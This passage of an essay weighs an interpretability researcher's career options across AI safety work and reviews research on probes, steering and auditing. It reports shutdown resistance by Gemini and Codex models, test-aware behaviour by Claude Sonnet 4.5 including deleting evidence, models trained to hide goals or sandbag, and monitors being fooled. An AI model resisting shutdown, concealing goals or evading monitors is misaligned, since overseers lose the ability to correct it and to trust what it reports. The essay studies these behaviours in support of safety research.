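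Another commenter defended ambitious work by arguing that when developers use a warning signal from pragmatic work to correct a model, they also push the model towards hiding that signal. Deeper understanding might let developers fix the cause instead, and might be harder for the model to evade. The commenter thought this understanding could still arrive in time, since powerful AI may be more than a few years away, AI may do much of the research, and some approaches are promising, in the sense that they might lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

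A ten-year programme is hard to reconcile with Amodei's argument. If the kind of AI he fears arrives in 2027, a programme that began in late 2025 will finish about eight years late, unless AI speeds it up. If AI does most of the research, people like Ruth will mainly contribute by doing the preparatory work. Anyone who uses both arguments has to believe either that powerful AI will take longer than Amodei fears or that AI can do much of the interpretability research itself.

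### Ambitious work in 2026

The most encouraging recent result is in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which takes apart a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Parameters are the numbers that are set during training and determine what a model does. Most earlier methods describe the activations that pass through a model, but this one works on the parameters themselves. It writes each of the model's tables of parameters as a sum of many very simple tables, and searches for a sum in which only a few of them matter for any given input.

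An explanation like this can go wrong if the pieces that seem irrelevant matter in combination. The researchers therefore used an algorithm to search for the most damaging way to remove those pieces, and trained the decomposition until the model gave nearly the same output even then. They then traced how the model chooses between pronouns such as "his" and "her" and how it closes brackets. Finally, they edited by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions, which changed the model's behaviour in a predictable way.

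Nobody had taken a whole language model apart by this kind of method before, so the work is an advance for the ambitious programme. But Bushnaq and colleagues call the edit a proof of concept, and their case studies cover only a few of the things the model can do. The model is also tiny, since OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 2,600 times as many.

*AlgZoo*, a post from January 2026, was less encouraging. It presented a set of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that were still uninterpreted. Splitting a model into readable pieces evidently gives researchers only a partial account of how it works. The year's results therefore make it more believable that ambitious work can succeed eventually, but give little evidence about whether it can do so within ten years.

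### Discoveries that nobody planned

One commenter on the DeepMind team's change of direction objected to choosing research by its expected usefulness. The commenter thought that asking how work will reduce risk, or whether it will be useful within ten years, steers people away from important science, which often begins with open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted, before developing their theories, how those theories would change the world. On this view, Ruth should not choose among her offers by estimating how much good she would do in each.

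The same commenter regarded interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of what an agent is, as roughly the only robustly good safety work, and thought evaluations and almost all governance work might be good, bad or neither. If that is right, Ruth gives up very little by choosing interpretability, because her other offers may be worth nothing. Another researcher replied that most progress in the world comes from piecemeal improvements, and that such improvements together substantially reduce the risk from AI. A third pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the research that created the danger.

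David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, made a gentler case at a workshop in December 2025. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares pragmatic interpretability to glassmaking in Venice, where craftsmen in 1600 were turning their glass into spectacles. Nine years later Galileo used the same glass to make a telescope, pointed it at the sky for no practical reason and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that this was not idle curiosity, since Galileo had long been working on the great questions of astronomy, and Bau revised the text to make that clearer. Practical work also deserves some credit, because a Dutch spectacle-maker had applied for a patent on the telescope the year before.

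A Stanford academic's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives induction heads as an example of an interpretability finding that proved unexpectedly useful. Induction heads are parts of a model that continue patterns from earlier in the text. Their discovery later helped researchers improve state space models, a different design for language models. This supports the claim that basic findings have unexpected uses, but in this case the use was to make models more capable, which isn't the kind of benefit safety funders are paying for.

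If researchers had to prove every project useful, they might also stop looking for such findings. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when people judge interpretability against methods that take fewer resources and look only at behaviour, only work that beats those methods survives, whether or not it explains anything.

Open-ended work is hard to judge because slow success and failure can look the same for years. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's activations into components that people can recognise. Team members later felt that their first six months had taught them little about whether the technique could do what they hoped. They agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expect too many to do so because they enjoy it.

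Suppose one curiosity-led project in a hundred produces a discovery worth 1,000 units of good, and the rest produce nothing. The average project is then worth 10 units, more than the 8 that Ruth would produce in a year at the evaluation group. If only one in two hundred succeeds, the average falls to 5 and she should take the evaluation job. A few years of results from a small field can't distinguish those two success rates. The examples of Newton and Galileo don't help much either, because hardly anyone remembers the curious people who found nothing. The argument from unplanned discovery therefore supports keeping some people on open-ended work, but it doesn't settle how many, or whether Ruth should be one of them.

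### People who would not do other safety work

Jonas is a university researcher who designs image classifiers. Unlike Ruth, he has no other safety offers and isn't looking for any. If he switches to interpretability and does 2 units of good a year, safety is 2 units better off. When Ruth takes the interpretability job, she does 5 units of good but gives up the 8 she would have done in other safety work, so safety is 3 units worse off.

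Amodei wants to attract people like Jonas. He thinks interpretability suits universities because it resembles basic science and much of it needs little computing power. He complained that academics sometimes resist it, citing reports that a leading conference had rejected a popular interpretability workshop on what seemed to be a pretext. The resistance can't be very strong, given how many interpretability papers the big conferences now accept.

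The argument holds only if the people doing the work are outsiders. Most people who have recently published safety papers at conferences seem to be, since few of those papers have visible links to safety organisations. But the people who set the direction of the field are more often insiders. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets out a long agenda for the field, and only seven of its first 25 authors gave a university affiliation. Most of the others were at AI companies or safety organisations. One of the seven, Max Tegmark, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, so at least one of the academics also had other safety work to do.

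The 2026 study of the 67-million-parameter model had no university authors. Four of the eight work at Goodfire, three were at MATS and one is independent. Two papers are a small sample, but people who can do work like that could probably also get jobs in evaluations or control. Their opportunity cost is much closer to Ruth's than to Jonas's.

Academics may also want different things from interpretability. Bau divides his lab's research into detecting deception, helping people learn from AI, and understanding what thinking is. He considers the second the most important, but gave his talk in defence of the third. Such work takes almost nothing away from other safety research, but it may not add much to safety either. It can even slightly hinder other safety research if an experienced safety researcher has to supervise it.

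The wider pool is therefore a good reason to welcome Jonas, but if anything it weakens the case for keeping Ruth. As more academics take up interpretability, they will make more of its discoveries without her. She would add most on projects they can't do, such as studying the internals of the newest commercial models, which companies rarely let outsiders see.

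## The case for giving interpretability researchers different problems

People who argue for leaving interpretability and people who argue for staying in it both treat it as a separate job from the rest of safety work. Some researchers think much of the competition for people would disappear if interpretability researchers applied their skills to different problems. On this view, Ruth could join the interpretability team and spend her year on a problem that is holding up the evaluation group.

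*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team at Google DeepMind posted in December 2025, makes this case most fully. The team used to aim to fully reverse-engineer models. It now asks what people with its skills can do to make very advanced AI go well, and admits that the answer often isn't interpretability in the classic sense.

### Why the team changed direction

The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability, including its own. Most interpretability methods also examine the computation behind a single word, but a model may now write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, choosing each one partly at random and using tools along the way. Explaining one word therefore explains little of what the model did. But models also now do things that safety researchers could once only speculate about, such as recognising when they are being tested,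 so there is more worth studying.

The team's year of work on sparse autoencoders was also a major factor. These small extra networks rewrite a model's activations as a mixture of a few "features", ideally recognisable ones, from a very long list. Researchers scored the networks by how closely the rewritten activations matched the originals for a given number of features, and the team found designs that scored better. But nobody knew how much a slightly smaller error mattered, even though a perfect match would have been wonderful.

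The team learned more once it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on their features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Attempts to remove particular knowledge from a model with them also went badly. The autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a given person or place. But Nanda said in a talk that when researchers already knew which concept they wanted, the autoencoders did worse than "dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes".

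The team then cut back this research. It thought the technique had some use, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it instead of into other work. The team thinks it could hardly have been confident of this from the matching scores alone. It didn't abandon the technique, however. That December, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders and similar tools that outsiders can use to study its Gemma models.

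Google DeepMind still regards complete reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several. The team finds it "pretty hard to tell" whether too many people work on this approach, but claims that the marginal researcher would do more good working on a practical problem.

### Goals, test tasks and simple methods

Under the new approach, a project usually starts from a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help if reached, such as stopping models from acting differently during tests. Nobody can try this on the models of 2030, so the team looks for a "proxy task" that it can measure on an existing model. Here, the team would take a current model that behaves better in tests and try to remove the difference. The team checks a proxy task by asking whether success would convince it that the goal was closer. For example, a lie detector that only catches models writing "I should lie now" could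 score perfectly on a poor test but miss every model that lies without writing this.

Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team advises them to start somewhere likely to matter, such as real misbehaviour by a deployed model, and then, after about two weeks, to stop and look for a prediction that would test what they have found. It holds projects on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard, because those models' quirks may not carry over to large ones. Much of the ambitious programme's best recent work is on such models.

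The team also tries the simplest methods first. While working through maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. To find out why, the researchers started by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, rather than studying its activations. The model seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down took priority. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to prioritise shutdown, Gemini always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer wording, so confusion may not explain every case.

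Starting with simple methods saves time, but it also makes the work less connected to interpretability. Anyone in Ruth's evaluation group could have read that chain of thought and changed the prompt.

### The test that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

The team's main example is work at Anthropic that an ordinary evaluation group would have struggled to do. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model has been sharing its employer's secrets with students, and a maintenance window gives it a chance to delete the evidence without leaving a record before a compliance scan. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test. It might have been a better model, or it might have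 behaved well because it thought someone was checking.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how interpretability researchers tried to separate the two. They gave the model pairs of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and recorded its activations at the end of each as a list of numbers. Then they subtracted the "real" list from the "fictional" one. If the lists were (3, 1, 4) for fictional and (1, 1, 5) for real, the difference would be (2, 0, −1), though real lists are far longer. Most of what the two prompts have in common cancels out, so the difference roughly marks the direction in which the activations move when the model treats something as fiction. Researchers call this a steering vector.

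They then reran the scenarios, subtracting a multiple of the vector from the activations at every word. With the toy numbers, an activation of (5, 2, 3) becomes (3, 2, 4), which is closer to what the model would have computed if it took the scenario to be real. Too small a multiple has no effect, and too large a multiple makes the model produce gibberish.

Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of the scenarios when its recognition of tests was suppressed in this way. In the company secrets scenario, it deleted the files. Its original answer to that scenario had not mentioned a test, which suggests that a model's suspicion can affect its behaviour without appearing in its answer. If so, evaluators can't fix the problem by discarding transcripts in which the model says it is being tested.

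Google DeepMind says the tests "weren't measuring alignment; they were measuring evaluation awareness". Anthropic's results are less dramatic. The researchers tried steering with 14 directions, and most produced misbehaviour in 5% of the scenarios or fewer, often in none. Even the worst result was better than Sonnet 4's. On a research-sabotage test, steering raised the rate from zero to a few per cent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. On a financial-crimes test, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained part of the improvement, and that the model also seemed fairly well behaved in its own right.

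The vectors might also have represented something about good behaviour along with the idea of a test, in which case removing them would make any model act worse. Anthropic couldn't rule this out. It also pushed the model in ten randomly chosen directions, and none led to misbehaviour, so not just any disturbance to the model produces the effect.

This was evaluation work, because it produced a more believable test result rather than an explanation of how the model recognises tests. The usual remedy is to write more realistic scenarios, but models can often tell when another model wrote the text, which rules out most of the easy ways to produce scenarios in bulk. Steering avoids this problem but requires access to the model's internals and some practice in altering them. The people at Anthropic who had both were on Jack Lindsey's interpretability team, which has five members.

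Nanda concludes that one subtraction was enough, without near-complete understanding of the model. That is true of the steering itself, but a sparse autoencoder had helped Anthropic choose the problem by showing that features for fake or fictional content were among those that grew most during training. Suppressing one of those features was also among the most effective interventions in longer simulated conversations. The case therefore supports using simple methods on a known problem, but it also illustrates the kind of discovery for which the team still recommends autoencoders.

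### Five claimed advantages

Google DeepMind lists five things that interpretability researchers tend to be good at: working with internals, investigating a single question about a model in depth, forming and testing hypotheses, gaining qualitative insight into what drove a particular behaviour, and unsupervised discovery (finding things nobody had thought to look for). How far these skills carry over to other safety work needs separate evidence, but the list already shows where Ruth would be hard to replace.

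Interpretability researchers' most distinctive skill is working with model internals. Few evaluators have steered a model or trained a probe on its activations, and many evaluation groups test commercial models whose internals they can't access.

Unsupervised discovery is only partly distinctive to interpretability. Researchers looked inside a model trained on moves from the board game Othello and found that it keeps track of the board. But the team has also looked for surprises by having other language models read the records of Gemini 3 Pro's training, which requires no access to activations. This turned up signs of frustration such as "My trust in reality is fading". Qualitative insight is also only partly distinctive. The team uses sparse autoencoders for it but often begins with the chain of thought, which an evaluator can read just as well.

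Deep dives and hypothesis testing are part of good empirical research in general. The team says that a scientific mindset is "hardly unique to interpretability", although it thinks this mindset is more common among interpretability researchers than among people who build the most capable models. It suspects this is partly because safety researchers who like experiments have tended to choose interpretability. If so, Ruth would bring the same habits to the evaluation group, so having them is no reason for her to prefer the interpretability team.

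The Google DeepMind team applies comparative advantage to its own projects. In a companion post on choosing problems, it says interpretability has only a limited edge in AI control, mainly in monitors that need little compute and in investigating suspicious behaviour that a monitor has flagged. It also warns people who want to use model internals to improve training that they have to beat the very strong alternative of "just get better data". It is more interested in working out whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or confused, since the two call for completely different responses. That means gathering evidence about one incident, which is much easier than proving that a model is safe.

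### Whether practical targets squeeze out understanding

In May 2026 *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objected that this compromise combines the drawbacks of both approaches. Its author imagines two scoreboards, one for whether researchers learned something real about how a model works and one for whether some safety measure improved. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to keep both, but the author expects the second to dominate because an improved measure is much easier to show to other people. Researchers would still do the extra work of studying model internals, but only the projects that beat less demanding methods would survive.

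The essay's example is natural language autoencoders, an Anthropic method that trains Claude to translate its own activations into ordinary text. Anthropic acknowledges that the translator could describe things that aren't in the activations. The author concludes that the method may fail by both standards, since nobody can trace a description back to its source and a safety team could be monitoring fabricated thoughts.

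The claim about cost is the weaker half of the objection, because methods that use internals are sometimes far cheaper than the alternative. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Having a second language model read every request can double the cost of running the first. A probe reuses activations the first model has already computed, and the best probes were about as accurate as a language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe handled the clear cases and passed the doubtful ones to a language model, the combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since put probes for this purpose into Gemini. These probes do little to stop attackers who keep adapting their prompts.

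The probes don't answer the other half of the objection, since a detector can work without anyone learning how the model represents a cyberattack. The best reply is that a measurable task can itself test understanding. In one study that the team admires, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Google DeepMind argues that beating a simpler method matters when the contribution is a new method, but that an explanation only has to make a surprising prediction that comes true, provided that what it explains matters for safety. The natural language autoencoders can be tested in a similar way. Nanda and collaborators recently posted WorkspaceBench, a set of 3,356 questions that measures how well such translators read what a model is computing.

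One project from June 2026 did well by both measures. Most language models write one word after another, so anyone can read their reasoning as it appears. DiffusionGemma instead starts with a block of random words and revises the whole block repeatedly, passing along lists of numbers between revisions that people can't read directly. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) measured the longest stretch of computation the model can do without producing anything readable. If the lists count as unreadable, that stretch is 28.6 times as long as in the comparable Gemma model. But when they cut the lists down to a few likely words for each position, the model did just as well on tests of ability, and those words were mostly guesses at the final text. If the lists count as readable, the figure falls to 1.1 times. They also found cases where the model worked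 things out in a different order from the order of its text, and confirmed that a monitor could learn about as much from its output as from the ordinary model's.

Practical work can postpone the need for understanding without removing it, as *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues about probes for deception. A team can build such a probe without knowing how the model deceives, but it then has to establish that the probe will work in the cases that matter. The Gemini probes had a mild version of this problem, because designs that worked on short prompts did badly on long ones. The researchers could collect long prompts and check, but nobody has a collection of models confirmed to be scheming on which to test a deception probe. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review of the team's approach, raises the related worry that the harder people work on a proxy task,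 the further it may drift from the goal it stands for. The team agrees and tells researchers to keep looking for ways their own task could mislead them.

How much understanding the work still produces will depend on how managers run it. Lindsey's team uses measurable tasks mostly at the end, to confirm its findings, and avoids letting them guide the earlier work. DeepMind's researchers admire the results but think few others could copy the method, since Lindsey's team has good judgment and can study new models before almost anyone else.

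### New work or a new label

Giving Ruth a different problem could reduce the loss from having her in interpretability. In the earlier example, she did 5 units of good a year there and would have done 8 in the evaluation group, a loss of 3. Suppose she joins the interpretability team but studies models that recognise tests, and this is worth 9 units because few evaluators could do it. She then does 1 unit more than she would have in the evaluation group. If she instead spends the year reading transcripts and rewriting prompts, she does at most 8 units, and the interpretability team has become a second evaluation group. That would still be better than 5, but it would mean the critics were right that she was needed in evaluations.

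Google DeepMind's probes and DiffusionGemma study in 2026 depended on skill with model internals, but another of its projects that year did not. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then by rewarding it for what it does (reinforcement learning). The interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had been through only the first stage, gave them the usual fine-tuning, and compared them with the finished models. The team was surprised to find that the two sets behaved very similarly on tests of misalignment, unsafe answers and cheating, so most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour comes from the first two stages. A commenter suggested another explanation, that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might not be very good. The team doesn't claim that the result holds for other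 companies' models.

The team knew from the finding where to intervene, and the obvious next step was to remove bad examples from the fine-tuning data. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that this works surprisingly poorly and considers seven possible reasons. This is useful research on training, and a good training researcher could have done it. Shah and Farquhar's (2026) review of the company's work on the risks of advanced AI, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, lists both studies under alignment, not interpretability. So some people with interpretability in their team's name now do other safety work, which a headcount based on team names would not show.

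The interpretability team has also built simple AI agents that report how one version of a model behaves differently from another. Shah and Farquhar say these agents have already helped several of the company's alignment projects. This is perhaps the clearest case of interpretability researchers contributing to another branch without leaving their own.

It is harder to tell how much of this would have happened anyway. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, find it plausible that much of the safety group's recent work would not have been done by anyone else. They were writing a job advertisement, but their reasoning is sensible, since few people have access to Google's unreleased models and training data. That access also makes the team's record a poor guide for Ruth if her offer comes from a small nonprofit. The team believes its approach suits outsiders too, and simple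 methods do need less computing power, but an outsider couldn't have run the comparison on Gemini.

The position also leaves open how many people should work on each problem. Nanda says his team starts with everything that might help, then keeps the problems that are essential, suit interpretability researchers and can be studied on today's models. This is a sensible way for an existing team to choose projects, but it leaves out too much for someone who hasn't yet joined a team, because it drops projects better suited to debate researchers, however valuable they are.

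So far the new targets have mostly been in evaluations, monitoring and training. Evaluations already have about as many people as interpretability does. Scalable oversight, which has far fewer, has gained much less. A separate group at Google DeepMind works on oversight, mostly through debate experiments it has not yet published. Technical governance gains a little, since Farquhar and Shah count the DiffusionGemma study's measure of hidden computation among the tools that future rules may need. If Ruth would do the most good in oversight or at the government institute, better problems on the interpretability team won't make up for her absence from that work.

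## How well interpretability skills transfer to other safety work

Ruth will do more good in evaluations, oversight or government only if she is good at the work there. The earlier figures, 5 units of good a year in interpretability and 8 in the evaluation group, were based on the assumption that she would be. Suppose she would achieve 8 if she were as productive an evaluator as she is an interpretability researcher. At 62.5% of that productivity she would achieve 5, the same as in interpretability, so she should stay in interpretability if she would be less productive than that.

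Time spent learning matters less if the move lasts. If Ruth achieves nothing in her first six months in the evaluation group, she does 4 units of work in the first year, compared with 5 if she had stayed, but after two years she has done 12 rather than 10. Someone who thinks very powerful AI is about to arrive, and that only the next year or so counts, should be more reluctant to retrain.

### What the jobs ask for

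Job advertisements are the best available evidence of which skills employers want, although they describe only the minimum needed to get hired. The table compares the skills in two advertisements from 2026 with those that *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) lists for governance. That paper reviews about three years of writing on hiring in the field.

| Skill | METR, running evaluations | AI Security Institute, Model Transparency | Governance jobs |
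|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Required | Required for engineers | Not listed |
| Running AI agents | Part of the job | Required | Not listed |
| Research judgment | A bonus | Required for scientists | Listed |
| Working with model internals | Not mentioned | A bonus | Not listed |
| Training very large models | Not mentioned | A bonus for engineers | Not listed |
| Explaining results to outsiders | A bonus | Part of the job | Listed |
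| Knowing how government works | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Listed |

The skill that most sets interpretability researchers apart is working with model internals, and none of the three columns lists it as a requirement. Any good experimenter could offer these employers most of what Ruth could.

### Evaluations

METR (2026) says in its job postings that it is hiring mainly for the group that runs its evaluations, which needs software engineering and research execution much more than "research science". METR's posting *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* requires strong engineering, speed and close attention to detail. People in this job run the tests, read transcripts, connect new models to METR's agent software, and write up the results for companies and regulators. Ruth already writes experimental code quickly and is used to doubting her own results, but she probably has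 less experience building software that other people depend on.

METR's specialist jobs are further from her experience. The cloud engineer needs at least eight years of professional work on cloud infrastructure, because the evaluations run in many thousands of containers (isolated computing environments) at once. Familiarity with AI safety is only a bonus. The *Task Development Engineer* needs several years of software engineering and experience building hard evaluations. The *Security Engineer*'s work would include sandboxing, which means confining agents so they can't reach outside systems.

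Security also matters in the research itself. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Ruth might learn to read transcripts like an evaluator in a month or two, but without a background in security she wouldn't learn to attack a company's monitoring system in that time.

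Beth Barnes, METR's founder, complained to 80,000 Hours that METR couldn't find a senior software engineer, "not even an ML engineer". METR was short of people rather unlike Ruth. But Barnes also said that METR would accept any mix of research and engineering skill for senior research posts if the combination was good enough, so a strong interpretability researcher could qualify.

Ruth would fit in faster on the Model Transparency team at the AI Security Institute. The team studies why tests and monitoring are becoming less reliable, for example because models recognise tests or write out reasoning that doesn't match what they are doing. One possible project would use probes and sparse autoencoders to find misalignment that behavioural tests miss. The team's research scientists need hands-on experience with language models, and auditing their internals counts.

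The institute also requires every applicant to this team to be able to build and supervise AI agents and check their work. As agents do more of the coding, Ruth's speed at it matters less and her habit of checking results matters more.

Nobody seems to have measured how long such a move takes. Nanda's trainees often produce a conference paper within three or four months. Ruth starts with more experience than they do, so a similar time is a reasonable guess for a move into ordinary evaluation research. The advertisements suggest that a move into infrastructure or security would take years.

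### Where METR's staff came from

The backgrounds of METR's staff could show how often people move into evaluations from other safety research, but people who know the staff disagree about how to count. In a 2026 online argument about Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, Barnes wrote that METR hadn't taken much of the field's experienced technical talent. She thought only two or three of its current employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. A critic recognised about half the names on the staff list as people who had been around the AI safety community for four to eight years, and named 14 of them, including Barnes.

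Barnes answered name by name, saying that one person had joined partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science, another had joined straight after an undergraduate degree, and several had done grantmaking or other non-technical work. She agreed that at least three of the 14, including herself, had worked in technical safety, and added a fourth whom the critic had missed. She also admitted that her original wording had overstated the point. The critic agreed that METR hadn't noticeably reduced the supply of technical safety researchers, but thought Anthropic had reduced it a great deal. Barnes had listed 30 people at Anthropic who, as far as she knew, had already spent years on technical safety elsewhere.

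Barnes counted people's previous jobs, while the critic counted people who would probably be doing some other safety project if METR didn't exist. The critic's count is a better measure of how much talent METR draws away from other safety work. A student who has cared about AI risk for five years and joins METR after graduating isn't leaving a safety job, but some other safety organisation has probably lost a recruit. If about half of METR's staff are like this, evaluation groups and interpretability teams do compete for people, mostly before those people have specialised.

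Barnes's count is better evidence on whether skills transfer. METR had about 31 staff in the 2025 headcount, so even four or five former safety researchers would be a small minority. It has evidently made good evaluators of people with other backgrounds. It recently hired researchers from top doctoral programmes and gave permanent jobs to some of its infrastructure contractors, which is consistent with this. Ruth could probably learn the work too, but so could many people who have never studied a model's internals, and METR would lose less by hiring one of them instead than the field would lose by moving her.

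### Finding a planted goal

If interpretability skills help people evaluate models, they should help them find a goal that someone has deliberately hidden in a model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and then to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know about the goal investigated the model, and three found it. The team that failed could only send the model messages, while the others could also study its internals and training data.

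Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the result was one of his two favourite examples of interpretability being useful. One team with a sparse autoencoder won so easily that its only member in New York finished before its other members, on the Pacific coast, had started work. The Pacific coast members formed a separate team, which did less well.

The experiment shows that researchers with full access can find a hidden goal, but it can't show how much interpretability helped them. The successful teams could also search the training data, and some of the methods needed no access to the model's internals, such as getting the model to write the user's next message instead of its own. The New Yorker's win is also ambiguous. If the former teammates kept the same tools, they did worse because of skill or luck.

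Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*, with an AI agent as the investigator. They trained versions of the openly available model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They instilled each behaviour in two ways and trained the model not to confess it in two ways, which made 56 models. The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

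With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58%. This tool had a second model write many different openings for a text, and the model under investigation continued them, often saying things it wouldn't say in conversation. The next two best tools were also "black-box", meaning they worked without examining the model's internals.

Tools that used a model's internals helped the agent audit some models, but on average they made it slightly worse at auditing the models best trained to keep quiet. A steering vector meant to make models more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%. Models steered this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

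Looking inside the model clearly helped in some cases. One model was subtly hostile to AI regulation, and the agent detected this in only one of 16 attempts by chatting with it. The agent succeeded in eight of 16 attempts with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools.

Some of the failures were the agent's fault. Another model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never worked out what the features meant. Ruth might have worked it out. The benchmark is therefore a fair test of how well a modest AI investigator uses these tools, but a weaker test of what a skilled person could do with them. As AI investigators improve, though, evaluation groups may need fewer people skilled with these tools.

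The test models may also distort the results. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that training a model to have a hidden behaviour can damage it in other ways. In one published collection, the altered models scored only about 86% as well as the original on a test of chat quality. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the altered models by a different method and compared how well nine interpretability tools worked before and after. One of the nine, the logit lens, which shows the words a model is closest to predicting partway through its computation, improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat ability recovered most.

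Damaged test models can therefore make an interpretability tool look worse than it is. Training a test model on one narrow behaviour can also make the tool look better than it is, because such training often leaves traces in the model's activations that are unusually easy to read.

Black-box methods also have limits. In an auditing game about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, they weren't enough to identify the sandbagging models. On present evidence, an evaluation group would gain something from Ruth's knowledge of internals, but she would also need to be good at questioning a model from the outside, which would be the more useful skill for many audits.

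### Scalable oversight

Oversight research resembles interpretability in its methods more than in its subject. Someone who studies debate has to design controlled experiments, write code to run language models and look hard for ways a debater could cheat. Ruth already does similar things. Her knowledge of model internals could also help, for instance if the judge could see the output of a probe for dishonesty.

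She would have more to learn about training. Interpretability researchers do fine-tune models, and Sheshadri and colleagues altered a 70-billion-parameter model with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. One of their two methods for instilling behaviours used 6,000 example conversations for each of 14 behaviours. Using reinforcement learning to teach two models to debate each other is harder. The training can go wrong in ways that take days to notice, and each attempt costs more. The AI Security Institute counts experience with reinforcement learning on models of 100 billion parameters or more as a bonus for its Model Transparency engineers, and few people outside large companies have had the chance to try it.

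Experiments with human judges also need more careful statistics. Suppose Ruth wants to know whether a new form of debate raises judges' accuracy from 70% to 75%. By the usual formula, she needs about 1,250 judgments of each form, old and new, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each judgment takes half an hour, the 2,500 judgments will take 1,250 hours of other people's time. She can collect activations for 2,500 prompts in an afternoon, so she may never have had to plan an experiment this carefully. She could learn the statistics in weeks, but she would get far fewer chances to correct a badly designed experiment.

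Slower feedback may be a bigger obstacle than any missing skill. Nanda says some people are very motivated by interpretability and its quick results, and could make themselves do ordinary machine learning but would find it a lot less motivating. Oversight research that depends on long training runs is closer to ordinary machine learning than evaluations are, so he would probably expect more of these people to struggle with it.

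### Technical governance

Technical governance is the hardest of the three moves to judge from a list of skills. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists understanding how government works, getting on with people across the political spectrum, writing clearly for non-experts, having a sense of political timing, and being an expert in a subject such as AI hardware or information security. It also lists combining technical and policy knowledge, such as being familiar with evaluations and able to apply that knowledge to a proposed law. Most jobs need only some of these skills.

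The review singles out direct experience of government, though it doesn't rank the skills. Some of the most desirable skills are hard to learn by reading, so employers often expect candidates to have worked with government institutions, for example as interns.

Suppose a ministry wants a rule that companies must check their models for hidden goals before release. Ruth knows which checks work and how a company could cheat on them. She doesn't know which agency could enforce the rule, what a company could refuse to hand over, what evidence would survive a legal challenge or who has to agree to the draft. If she gets any of these wrong, the rule may fail even if its technical content is sound. She could ask a colleague, but only about problems she knows enough to notice.

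Location and eligibility requirements also limit who can take these jobs. Governance jobs in the United States usually require living in or near Washington, and those in the European Union require living in Brussels. Some require citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy. The UK institute is more flexible than NIST about nationality but strongly prefers people eligible for a counter-terrorism check.

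But governments don't need one person to have every skill. DG CONNECT (2026), the European Commission department that contains the AI Office, expects to have about 40 contract jobs in that office in 2027 for enforcing the EU's AI Act. It is recruiting technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals. Ruth could apply as a technology specialist and learn how the Commission works from her colleagues. She would be useful on technical questions quite soon, but she might need years to gain the judgment and contacts of an experienced official.

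Governance research may suit interpretability researchers better than they expect. In 2023 Sam Clarke interviewed a small number of people hiring in the field. *Some talent needs in AI governance* reports a particular shortage of technical researchers who could take on questions nobody had clearly defined. Interpretability researchers often have to work out what to ask about a model before they can run an experiment. But they soon learn from the experiment whether the question was sensible, whereas someone who proposes a way to verify an international agreement may wait years for similar feedback.

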